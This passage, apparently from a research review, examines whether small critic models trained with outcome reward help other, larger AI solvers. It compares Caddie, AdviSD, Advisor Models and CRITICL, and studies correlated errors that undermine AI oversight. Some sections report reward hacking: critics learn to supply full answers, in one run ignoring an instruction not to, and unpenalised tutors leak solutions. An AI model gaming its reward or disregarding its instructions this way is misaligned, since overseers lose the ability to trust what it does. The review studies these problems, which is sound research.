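Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic using only outcome reward, without a teacher. In Caddie, a frozen Qwen3-4B solver begins a task and pauses at a random step, between the first and the tenth for question answering. The critic, which starts from the same 4B model, writes 16 critiques of that state, and the solver finishes the task once after each. Because all 16 runs share the same earlier steps, a lucky start cannot make one critique look better than another.

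The update rule is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It stops pushing the probability of a token in a critique further once the token has become 28% more likely, or 20% less likely, than before the update. Critiques in the wrong format receive a reward of −1 without any run.

After training, the solver decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. This avoids fixed schedules, where the result can depend on which step the advice comes at. In a side experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 17.75% with one critique at step 3, below the 21.56% it scored without a critic in the main tests. With the same critic at step 4, it scored 30.88%. Polezhaev and colleagues could explain some such effects, for example when advice arrives just after the solver has committed to a wrong database entry, but not others.

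The main tests use MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. In one version, the solver searches 20 passages supplied with the question, and in the other, it searches Wikipedia. Each version has its own critic, and both critics trained only with Qwen3-4B. The table covers 200 questions with eight runs each. Kimi K3, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, is both a solver and an untrained critic in these tests.

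| Success rate (%) | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie | Caddie's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplied passages** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B (training solver) | 21.56 | 23.25 | 29.13 | 46.88 | 25.31 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44 | 34.75 | 36.00 | 41.63 | 13.19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63 | 45.31 | 41.13 | 55.94 | 9.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56 | 34.44 | 30.19 | 51.00 | 12.44 |
| **Wikipedia search** | | | | | |
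| Qwen3-4B (training solver) | 10.38 | 16.06 | 19.19 | 21.13 | 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.94 | 20.50 | 20.06 | 20.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.69 | 23.69 | 21.44 | 27.50 | 0.81 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.06 | 19.75 | 18.75 | 26.25 | 6.19 |

When passages are supplied, the critic clearly helps all three solvers it was not trained with, by 6.9 to 16.6 points more than the untrained critic does. These solvers gain 37% to 52% as much as the solver it was trained with. Polezhaev and colleagues do not report results for critics trained with the larger solvers in this setting, so it is unknown how much of those critics' benefit this one retains.

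With Wikipedia search, only Kimi K3 has a sizable gain. The standard error of each score is above 2 points, so a gain of 0.81 points could easily be chance. Weaker training of the Wikipedia critic explains part of the shortfall, since even Qwen3-4B's gain fell by more than half. It doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen3-30B-A3B's gain fell by about 94%. The result for Qwen3.8-27B is also fragile. In a side experiment that allowed one request for advice instead of three, it scored 19.06% with the Wikipedia critic, well below its score without a critic.

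The test conditions leave some doubt about what the critic improved. Kimi K3 alone scores lower than the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that the scores depend on more than research ability. An answer counts only if it matches a reference answer exactly, apart from capital letters, punctuation and articles. A solver that finds the right person but adds a middle name gets no credit. Outcome reward could therefore teach a critic to steer solvers towards the expected form of answer, and the experiments do not separate this effect from better searching. The conditions may also have differed slightly in the Wikipedia tests. The description of the setup mentions a minimum of three searches for all the comparison runs, but for the trained critics it mentions this rule only with supplied passages.

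A capable model does not automatically give useful advice. As a critic, Kimi K3 helped Qwen3-4B in both settings, but it lowered the scores of the three larger solvers in four of six cases. The largest loss, 8.4 points, came when Kimi K3 advised another copy of itself, although the trained 4B critic had raised that solver's score by 12.4 points.

Caddie also worked on ALFWorld, where a separate critic raised Qwen3-4B's score from 23.79% to 49.72%. The untrained critic lowered it to 20.24%. That test included no solvers that the critic hadn't seen in training.

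### Changing the task and the solver together

A harder test changes both at once. Polezhaev and colleagues applied the two MuSiQue critics to three new tasks without further training. One task, DeepDive, consists of questions that require web research. The other two come from τ³, a simulation of customer service in which the solver talks to a customer, follows company policy and changes bookings or orders. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

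| Success rate (%) | DeepDive | τ³ Retail | τ³ Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 48.83 | 50.31 | 74.38 |
| Untrained 4B critic | 46.09 | 53.75 | 74.38 |
| Kimi K3 as critic | 41.80 | 59.69 | 62.50 |
| Caddie, trained on supplied passages | 44.53 | 59.06 | 75.63 |
| Caddie, trained on Wikipedia search | 49.80 | 58.12 | 78.12 |

The Retail result is the most impressive because both critics had trained only on looking up facts, with a much smaller solver, yet they added about 8 to 9 points on a task that involves conversation and irreversible actions. The untrained critic added 3.4 points. The Airline gains are small, and the larger one is only six more successes in 160 runs (20 tasks, eight runs each).

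On DeepDive, the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the score from 48.83% to 44.53%. The same critic raised Qwen3-4B's score on DeepDive from 26.95% to 29.10%, so the new task alone does not explain the fall. A critic trained to work from a closed set of 20 passages may give poor advice about the open web to a solver that already searches well. The critic trained on Wikipedia did not lower the score there, which fits this explanation. But the fall is 22 runs out of 512, not much larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence for any particular cause.

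The untrained critic and Kimi K3 also lowered this solver's DeepDive score, and one recorded run shows how that can happen. The solver had already found the paper that the question asked for, but the untrained critic recommended checking a co-author's university. The solver used its remaining budget on that and never gave a valid answer. In the matching run, the trained critic advised the solver to answer at once and wrote out the title to give, although the critic had been instructed not to answer the question.

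### Imitation and outcomes compared

Both approaches produced small critics that helped larger, unseen solvers, but the help came from different sources. The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* learned from Claude Opus 4.6, which guided the two Qwen solvers far better than the small critic did. Its success shows that a small model can pass on some of a strong model's judgement with less compute, but it is less informative about whether people could supervise a system stronger than any teacher they have. Caddie is closer to that situation because no model in its training was larger than 4 billion parameters. However, it needed questions with known answers, which a supervisor of very capable systems may not have.

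The critics also differed in which solvers they helped most. On supplied passages, Caddie's critic helped its training solver about twice as much as any unseen solver, while the imitation-trained critic helped Qwen3-Next no more than it helped most unseen solvers. One would expect this difference if training on outcome reward adapts a critic to one solver's reactions and training by imitation does not. This is far from proof, since the studies share no task or solver, and Qwen3-4B also started with the lowest score.

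One critic in the Caddie tests, Agent-RRM, was trained to reproduce a teacher model's critiques and scores. It lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on τ³ Airline from 74.38% to 49.38%. But Agent-RRM is meant to guide the revision of finished attempts, so this is not a fair test of whether a critic can learn to give advice during a task by imitating a teacher.

Imitation needs much less data than Caddie's training method. *Steer, Don't Solve* used 4,532 critiques from one of its two solvers' runs and a similar number from the other's. Caddie was trained for 2,000 updates with a batch size of 128, which implies at least a quarter of a million critiques, nearly all followed by a run to the end of the task.

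### Advising Gemini and Claude

Apart from Kimi K3, the solvers discussed so far are modest by late-2026 standards. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B critics to advise two commercial models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each critic trained directly with the solver it was meant to help, so the main results are about whether a weaker model can guide a stronger one, not whether a critic trained with one solver can help another.

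Before each solver response, the critic either gives advice or abstains. It is trained with both an outcome reward and a teacher model. After an imperfect run, another model reviews the whole record and marks up to five points where the advice was wrong, missing or unnecessary. The teacher is a copy of the critic that can see this review, while the critic being trained cannot.

Many of these corrections concern advice that made no difference to the solver, and learning from them can make the critic worse elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues therefore estimate how much the original advice mattered. They take the solver's recorded response, with tokens y₁ to y_T, and compute

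c = (1/T) · Σ [ log P(yₜ | history with the advice) − log P(yₜ | history without it) ],

where each probability also takes the earlier tokens of the response into account. The critic itself supplies the probabilities, because companies seldom reveal those of their models. If c is close to zero, the advice hardly changed what the critic would have predicted, and the correction is dropped from the teaching. The threshold comes from advice written for unrelated tasks. Corrections for moments when the critic wrongly abstained always stay in.

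The next table gives scores on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns of conversation, and averages over four other benchmarks that the critics had not trained on.

| Score (%) | No critic | Untrained 8B | Outcome reward only | AdviSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, BFCL-v3 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BFCL-v3 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, new benchmarks | 74.5 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 77.2 |
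| Claude Sonnet 4.6, new benchmarks | 70.4 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 74.0 |

The 8B model's advice lowered every score until the model was trained, after which it raised them. On BFCL-v3, the trained critic also helped each solver more than a second copy of that solver did. With copies of themselves as critics, Gemini scored 59.2% and Claude 60.4%. A small critic can thus help a much stronger agent when it has been trained with that agent. On new benchmarks, the gains shrink to 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude, and training on outcome reward alone adds less than a point.

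In the one training run for which Agrawal and colleagues report such figures, with Claude as the solver, the critic also abstained more often as training went on, rising from 23.8% of responses in the first 20 updates to 43.5% in the second half. A critic that can abstain can avoid disrupting work that is going well, which the fixed schedule in *Steer, Don't Solve* does not allow.

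## Does the skill cross from one model family to another?

Some critics in the agent experiments helped solvers from other families. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie's critic with a small Qwen model, and on supplied passages it helped Kimi K3 about as much as it helped the larger Qwen solvers. The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* helped GPT-OSS, GLM and o3-mini, although it hadn't trained on any of their work. But these solvers also differed from the training solvers in size and ability, so the results don't show how much a change of family alone reduces a critic's benefit.

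A critic may help a solver from another family less, because that solver may make mistakes the critic has not practised on and may respond differently to the same advice. In CTRL and Caddie, however, both the critic and its training solver were Qwen models. A solver from another family is less likely to make the mistakes that such a critic overlooks, which could offset some of the disadvantage.

### Do related models make the same mistakes?

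*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Pairs drawn from 349 open models agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. In a second set of 71 models, many of them proprietary, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

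Their regressions estimate the effects of family and ability separately. Among the open models, sharing both a company and an architecture raised agreement by 14 percentage points, while agreement rose by only 5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the second set, which had no data on architecture, sharing a company added 2 points and higher accuracy added 13.5. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore share more mistakes than two weak models from the same company.

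Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for chance. If a is the average probability that two models choose the same option, and e is the probability expected of two independent models with the same accuracies, the similarity is

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e).

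Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.087 / 0.187, or about 0.46.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images, and their question-by-question results had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Both correlations must be partly due to questions that are hard for every model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,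 Claude and Gemini. But any two cautious forecasters would score high on that measure, because a surprising event makes both wrong in the same direction.

Shared mistakes can also make a critic worse. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models that weren't trained as critics accept or reject each other's answers on nine benchmarks. They measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the benefit is 15 points. Checking across families brought the largest benefit and self-checking the smallest, because models more often accepted wrong answers that resembled their own. These checkers gave verdicts without advice, but the result suggests that a critic from the solver's own family isn't always the best choice, even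 if a *training solver* from that family is the best choice.

### Do they respond to the same instructions?

Experiments with prompts are relevant to the second reason. A prompt optimiser searches for instructions that raise one model's score, and trying those instructions on other models shows how much the benefit depended on the original model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) ran this test with 559 chess puzzles and 49 pairs of different models. Scores rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that raised its own model's score the most lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

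Other results are also mixed. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned with DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and a few made results worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a model to write the prompts, which makes their experiment closer to a test of a trained critic. Their 9B Qwen model reads ten attempts by a solver, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the solver to use on every question. The reward is the solver's accuracy with that prompt. They trained the model on a set of puzzles with gpt-oss-20b as the solver, then gave it attempts by five new solvers. The table shows the average effect of ten prompts for each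 solver.

| Solver | Developer | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (training solver) | OpenAI | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | +12.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | OpenAI | −2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | −1.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Google | −3.4 |

The benefit carried over to a model six times larger in the same series but almost vanished elsewhere, even with two other OpenAI models. Size can't explain this, because Gemma-4-26B is close in size to the training solver. The explanation may lie in how the solvers already work. In an example from another benchmark, the trained model's prompt forbids guessing and requires every step and a final check. Both gpt-oss models ran at low reasoning effort, so they had much to gain from such instructions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 could use up to 32,000 tokens for thinking. But the other three new solvers also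 ran at low effort, so this can't be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues did not test the new solvers with prompts from the untrained model, which gave 5.5 of the 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b.

A similar method worked within another family. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a prompt writer with a mid-tier "Flash" model. The writer's prompts raised the stronger "Pro" model's score from 72.5% to 80% on one bracket-matching task.

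### Advisor Models

*How to Train Your Advisor* has the widest set of tests across providers. Asawa and colleagues' method, Advisor Models, trains small open models, mostly from the Qwen family, with GRPO and outcome reward, using cheap GPT and Gemini models as training solvers. The advisor and solver therefore already come from different families during training.

The advice comes at a different time in each of the three reasoning tasks:

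- **Taxes.** The solver works out a person's tax bill or refund from a profile and the filing instructions. The advisor reads this first attempt and gives advice, and the solver revises.
- **Translation.** The solver translates from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. The advisor gives its advice before the solver has written anything.
- **Coding.** The solver fixes issues in Tenacity, a Python library. The advisor gives advice at the start and again after every five steps.

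Only the tax advisor is strictly a critic, because only it comments on a complete attempt. The translation advisor gives its advice before the attempt. Asawa and colleagues found that, for taxes, advice on a first attempt worked better than advice given in advance. They suggest that commenting on an attempt is easier for the advisor because it turns the task into checking.

The next table shows each solver's results alone and with the trained advisor. The translation measure, chrF, scores how closely the short character sequences in a solver's translation match those in a reference translation, up to 100. For coding, lower is better because the aim was to resolve issues in fewer steps.

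| Task and measure | Solver | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, % correct (25 test cases) | GPT-4.1 mini (training solver) | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation, chrF (50 test sentences) | GPT-4o mini (training solver) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Coding, average steps (49 test issues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (training solver) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
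| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

### From a cheap model to its stronger relative

The tax advisor improved GPT-5.2's score by 18.4 points, compared with 12.0 for its own training solver. This doesn't fit Asawa and colleagues' statement that an advisor naturally brings the greatest gains to the solver it trained with. As in the *DeepCritic* experiment, the more capable solver may have made better use of the feedback.

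The tax test has only 25 cases, though, so the gain amounts to between four and five of them. The scores aren't whole numbers of cases, so they must be averages over repeated runs, but repeating the runs doesn't add new tax problems. GPT-5.2 also started only 2.4 points ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, so it was barely the stronger solver on this task. It may also have gained something from the second attempt itself. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score to 52.0%, which suggests that a second attempt with poor advice does harm, but GPT-5.2 might be better at finding its own errors.

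In translation, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6. Asawa and colleagues explain that the advisor had learned to supply knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked but GPT-5 mostly had already. GPT-5 alone scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini did with the advisor, and an expert human scored 51.6.

The coding advisor saved Gemini 3 Pro 5.4 steps per issue without changing the share of issues it resolved. The paper's abstract gives the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro as 24.6%, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training solver. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reduction is 17%. The reward was 0 for an unresolved issue and otherwise

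0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40,

so a fix in 10 steps earned 0.875 and one in 30 steps earned 0.625. This guarded against haste. An untrained advisor had cut Flash's average to 13.7 steps, but the share of issues resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training restored that share to 61.2% and kept most of the saving.

None of the stronger solvers has an advisor trained specifically with it, so it is unknown how much of such an advisor's benefit a transferred advisor retains. The estimate of 32,000 solver calls exactly matches the translation task, where every call would have gone to GPT-5.

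### From one provider to another

In an appendix, Asawa and colleagues pair the advisors with solvers from other providers. The coding advisor, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced GPT-5's step count by one, from 8.1. GPT-5 resolved 79.6% of the issues with the advisor and 78.4% without it. The translation advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 4.9 points, three times as much as it raised GPT-5's. They report that it also helped Qwen2.5-72B, which they chose because its training data probably contain more Chinese.

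The gains across providers are real, but they may owe little to skill in correcting mistakes. The coding advisor was trained and tested on issues from the same small library, so it could learn where things are in that code. After training, its first advice on one issue was just a command to search the code for the relevant word. The translation advisor had 200 examples to learn about Kalamang from. This kind of knowledge should help any solver that lacks it, regardless of provider. The tax task, the only one that involved critique in the strict sense, was not tested across providers.

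The advisor's model family seems to matter little in translation. When Asawa and colleagues replaced the Qwen advisor with Llama 3.1 8B and trained it with GPT-4o mini, the solver scored 42.5 chrF, down from 45.8 with the Qwen advisor.

Another group of tasks depends even more plainly on information. In these, the advisor learns hidden user preferences, such as how long a review each of five people wants. One of them, Matei, prefers reviews of 10 words. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for him, and afterwards 8 to 10. The reward is

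1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length),

which gives 1 for the exact length and 0.5 for a review twice as long as it should be. On 50 test prompts, the advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised the average reward of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.433 to 0.836. GPT-4o mini itself reached 0.94 with the same advisor.

Claude could not have guessed these preferences, however capable it is, so the size of the gain shows little about whether critique transfers between model families. The remaining difference between the two solvers is more informative. If every review missed its target by the same proportion, a reward of 0.94 would mean an error of about 6%, and a reward of 0.836 would mean an error of about 20%. Asawa and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved this advisor to GPT-5, which comes from the same provider as the training solver. They attribute that drop to advice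 tailored to GPT-4o mini, so such tailoring affects transfer within a provider too.

### Records of weaker models' mistakes

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, changed the model family while keeping size nearly constant. They collected wrong answers to mathematics problems from small Qwen and Llama models, then had GPT-4o-mini label the type of mistake in each and write a critique. They did not train a critic. Before a large solver attempts a new problem, it receives a prompt that includes up to five of these mistakes with their critiques.

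The method relies on small and large models in the same family making the same types of mistake. To test this, Wu and colleagues ranked the types by frequency and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. The combined ranking for the small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for Qwen2.5-72B, and the correlation for Llama was 0.88. Across families, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.43.

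They then gave each large solver the records from the other family. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary worked examples | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Correct examples retrieved for the problem | 69.3 | 63.9 |
| Critiques of the other family's mistakes | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| Critiques of its own family's mistakes | 71.6 | 66.2 |

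Critiques from the other model family raised scores over ordinary examples by a little over half as much as critiques from the solver's own family did (1.5 versus 2.8 points for Qwen, 1.6 versus 2.9 for Llama). But much of that smaller gain may come from seeing critiques of any kind. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the critiques no longer matched the solver's likely mistakes, Qwen2.5-72B still averaged 69.7, which is 0.9 points higher than with ordinary examples. That leaves only about 0.6 of Qwen's 1.5 points that might reflect mistakes common to both families.

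The paper's figures also conflict in places. With critiques from its own family, Llama-3.1-70B scores 76.1% on MATH in this experiment but 67.2% in the main results. The direction of the family effect in *CRITICL* is plausible, but its exact size is less trustworthy. *CoT-X* (2025) found a similar effect when it passed compressed reasoning from one model to another. The transfer was most reliable within a family but also worked across families.

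### Family or ability?

Advisor Models cannot separate the effect of model family from that of solver strength, because nearly every new solver differs from the training solver in both. In translation, starting score predicts the gain better than provider does. With the expert human score of 51.6 as a rough ceiling, the advisor closed 69% of the gap for GPT-4o mini, 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gained least even though it belongs to the same family as the training solver, probably because it needed the least help. In coding, the advisor cut steps by 17% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5, both frontier solvers. The smaller cut for GPT-5 could reflect a small loss from changing family, but GPT-5 already finished in about a quarter as many steps as Gemini 3 Pro, so it had fewer to cut.

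*RLPE* provides the strongest sign of a family effect in a trained model, because the benefit persisted with a sixfold increase in size but not with Gemma-4-26B. But Gemma is a newer model that may have needed different help, and without a prompt writer trained with Gemma for comparison, we can't tell how much help was possible. *CRITICL* has the better design, testing models of similar size from two families in both directions, but it has no trained critic. A study could combine the two approaches by training one critic with a small Qwen solver and another with a small Llama solver, then testing both on large solvers from each family.

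## What does a critic learn that carries over?

Whether a critic helps a new solver depends partly on what it learned in training. Training can teach it at least five kinds of thing, and each should help an unseen solver under a different condition:

| What the critic learned | Example | Should help a new solver that |
|---|---|---|
| To write usable critiques | Keeping to the format and to what happened in the run | can follow written advice |
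| Facts about the task | The vocabulary of a rare language | doesn't know them yet |
| Working habits | Searching code for a word instead of listing folders | doesn't work that way yet |
| One solver's weaknesses | Knowing that the solver stops searching too early | has the same weakness |
| To solve the task itself | Writing out a full solution to a mathematics problem | is worse at the task than the critic |

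Most critics probably learn a mixture. Researchers can't tell from the solver's score alone which part of the mixture raised it, so they have to read the critiques or change the training.

### Usable critiques

Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's critiques before and after it learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. The share that followed the required format rose from 43.4% to 85.8%. The share containing commands with no basis in the solver's run fell from 19.3% to 0%.

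The untrained critic also made the same diagnosis almost every time. It classed 330 of the 354 errors it flagged as failures to check the work, and it recommended running the test script. This advice sometimes stopped the solver from reviewing its own work on issues it would otherwise have solved.

Almost any solver should benefit from critiques that are well formed and free of invented commands, so some of the difference between a trained and an untrained critic may come from format alone. As a rough estimate, if malformed critiques have no effect, doubling the share of well-formed ones would double the untrained 8B critic's gain, from 1.2 to 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B and from 0.6 to 1.2 for Qwen3-Next. The trained 8B critic's gains were 5.0 and 5.2 points, so format would explain less than half of the difference. It could explain more if malformed critiques do harm.

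A prompt can supply some of this without training. Xie and colleagues prompt their critic for an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* allows only one or two high-level suggestions and forbids praise, which according to the paper makes training more stable.

### A file full of duplicates

Gandhi and colleagues describe a case, django-9296, that shows what a trained critic can add beyond good form. The solver was adding an `__iter__` method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. The solver used sed, a command-line editor, to insert the method after every line that matched a pattern. After the first insertion, the pattern matched in several places, so each new attempt added more copies.

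At step 10, the trained critic flagged two errors by the solver: repeating a step and choosing the wrong tool. It explained that the file now held several copies of the method, and advised the solver to look at the file and then rewrite it with a heredoc (a way to write a block of text to a file) or a Python script. The solver submitted a correct fix ten steps later.

This advice should carry over well, because the same sed command would produce the same duplicates for any solver. The critic needed to understand the tool and the state of the file, not the habits of a particular model. But a stronger solver might make this mistake less often or notice it without help.

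Gandhi and colleagues compare this case with one in which the untrained critic recommended a test that the solver hadn't prepared, and the solver then submitted a corrupted file. But the two cases involve different Django issues, so the comparison illustrates the difference between the critics but doesn't measure it. The trained critic also has bad runs. In one, on a third Django issue, it intervened 13 times, and the solver stopped acting on its repetitive guidance.

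### Facts and habits

Facts an advisor has learned help any solver that lacks them, which is why an advisor that had learned some Kalamang helped GPT-4o mini far more than GPT-5. In the extreme case, the solver already knows everything the advisor could teach it. Asawa and colleagues trained a 7B advisor for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500 and found no significant improvement after 20 passes over the data, which they attribute to how much the solver already knew about mathematics.

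Working habits can help even a solver that knows the subject. On the issue where the trained coding advisor began with just a search command, the untrained one had offered a four-step plan, sample code for a fix and instructions for checking it. More generally, training taught the advisor to recommend grep, which searches the text of files, over ls, which only lists file names. This is good advice in almost any code base for any solver that can run commands, although one that already searches efficiently will save few steps.

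A critic's knowledge of one solver's weaknesses carries over less well to other solvers. Advice to keep searching helps a solver that gives up too early, but it can distract one that already has the answer.

### How much detail?

Advice can also be more or less specific. Gandhi and colleagues compared two prompts for the teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, and trained one 8B critic on the critiques from each. The high-level prompt, which they used for their main critics, rules out code, commands and advice on where in the code to look. The detailed prompt allows specific actions, including commands and code. The table also includes Opus as the critic.

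| Issues resolved (%) | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| 8B critic trained on detailed critiques | 24.6 | 12.6 |
| 8B critic trained on high-level critiques | 25.2 | 13.8 |
| Opus, detailed critiques | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| Opus, high-level critiques | 38.2 | 26.8 |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that high-level critiques are better for training a small critic. They suggest that detailed critiques contain coding knowledge that a small model can't learn reliably. This is plausible, but the differences are only three and six issues out of 500. The larger difference is 1.2 points, while the confidence interval for the best critic's gain with Qwen3-32B extends 2.8 points either side. The detailed prompt also produced about 30% fewer usable critiques from one training solver's runs, so the amount of training data may have differed. The safer conclusion is that training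 on detailed critiques did not visibly help the small critic.

Opus had a large gain, of 9.8 points with Qwen3-Next and 13.8 with Qwen3-32B. To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues looked at 50 issues and counted how many lines of each final fix the solver had copied directly from a critique. With detailed critiques every five steps, the solver copied an average of 32% of lines, and more than 30% in 23 of the 50 fixes. With high-level critiques, it copied an average of 1%, and more than 30% in only one fix. The solver resolved 32 of these issues with detailed critiques and 22 with high-level ones.

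In one run, Opus found that a function was modifying its caller's data and wrote out a corrected version. The solver transcribed it over its next three messages and resolved the issue. In another, Opus left open whether the fix needed a new class. The solver decided that it did, wrote 46 lines around a class that the real fix doesn't contain, and failed to resolve the issue.

Copying a patch takes little skill, so a correct one should help almost any solver that can use the tools. But the benefit then comes from Opus's ability to write code, which an 8B critic mostly lacks. If a small critic gave a stronger solver complete patches, the solver might replace its own good code with something worse.

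The trained critic learned from high-level critiques, but its own critiques still included some specifics, such as a file and line number in the SymPy example. The results for the "high-level" critic therefore don't show how well purely strategic advice would work.

### When the critic becomes the solver

A critic trained by imitation gives as much detail as its teacher did. Training with outcome reward doesn't limit detail in this way, and it can favour critiques that simply contain the answer. In Caddie's main question-answering task, the critic usually can't give the answer at first, because the solver has to search for the evidence. A self-contained mathematics problem already includes everything the critic needs to work out the answer.

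Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on step-by-step mathematics and saw this happen. After a few hundred training steps, the critic was increasingly supplying solutions for the solver to follow. They don't say how often, but they explain why the reward encourages it. Suppose that the critic writes four critiques of the same attempt and the solver continues ten times after each (the numbers are invented):

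| Critique | Successful runs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct solution | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| Hint at the right method | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Vague advice | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Complete, wrong solution | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the advantage of the correct solution is (1 − 0.5) / 0.36, or 1.39. Training therefore encourages the correct solution five times as strongly as the useful hint, which earns less because the solver still has to work out the remaining steps and sometimes fails. Training also discourages wrong solutions, so the critic gets better at solving problems. No advice can earn more than a correct solution that the solver always copies, which already earns the maximum reward of 1.

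The main Caddie experiments use only one run per critique, so a hint that happens to work gets the same reward as a correct solution. But the hint works only six times in ten, so the correct solution still gets a higher average reward over many groups.

If the critic always gives a solution and the solver always copies it, the average reward equals the critic's own accuracy, whichever solver is used. Suppose such a critic solves 70% of problems. If the solver used in training scores 50% alone, it would gain 20 points. A weaker solver that scores 30% alone would gain 40 points, which would look like excellent transfer even though the critic has learned nothing about giving feedback. A stronger solver that scores 85% alone would lose 15 points if it copied every solution. It could do better by checking each solution before using it, but then the benefit would depend on the solver's own ability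 to judge solutions.

This strategy is harder in tasks with tools, but still possible. In the DeepDive run where Caddie's critic wrote out the title to give as the answer, the solver's search had already found that title. The critic helped by recognising that the evidence was sufficient. This could also help a stronger solver, because the critic doesn't need to know the answer beforehand.

### Evidence from AI tutors

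Research on AI tutors shows how strong the tendency to give answers can be. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen tutor to help a frozen Llama student model with mathematics problems. The reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty if judge models found that the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful.

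| Tutor | Student's gain (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained without a penalty | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution about three times as often as before training. This result supports the account of Polezhaev and colleagues, and it comes from different models and a different task format. The last row is more encouraging for transfer because the tutor trained with the penalty gave away far fewer solutions than its untrained version, yet the student gained more than twice as much as with the untrained tutor. Outcome reward can therefore teach a model to help in ways other than giving away the solution. The tutor was tested with the same student model it trained with, so these figures don't show whether that help would carry over to another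 student.

Another approach is to change the test so that knowing the original answer doesn't help. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) gave the student a similar problem after the conversation, with different numbers or a different story. They also hid the tutor's messages, so the student could use only its own.

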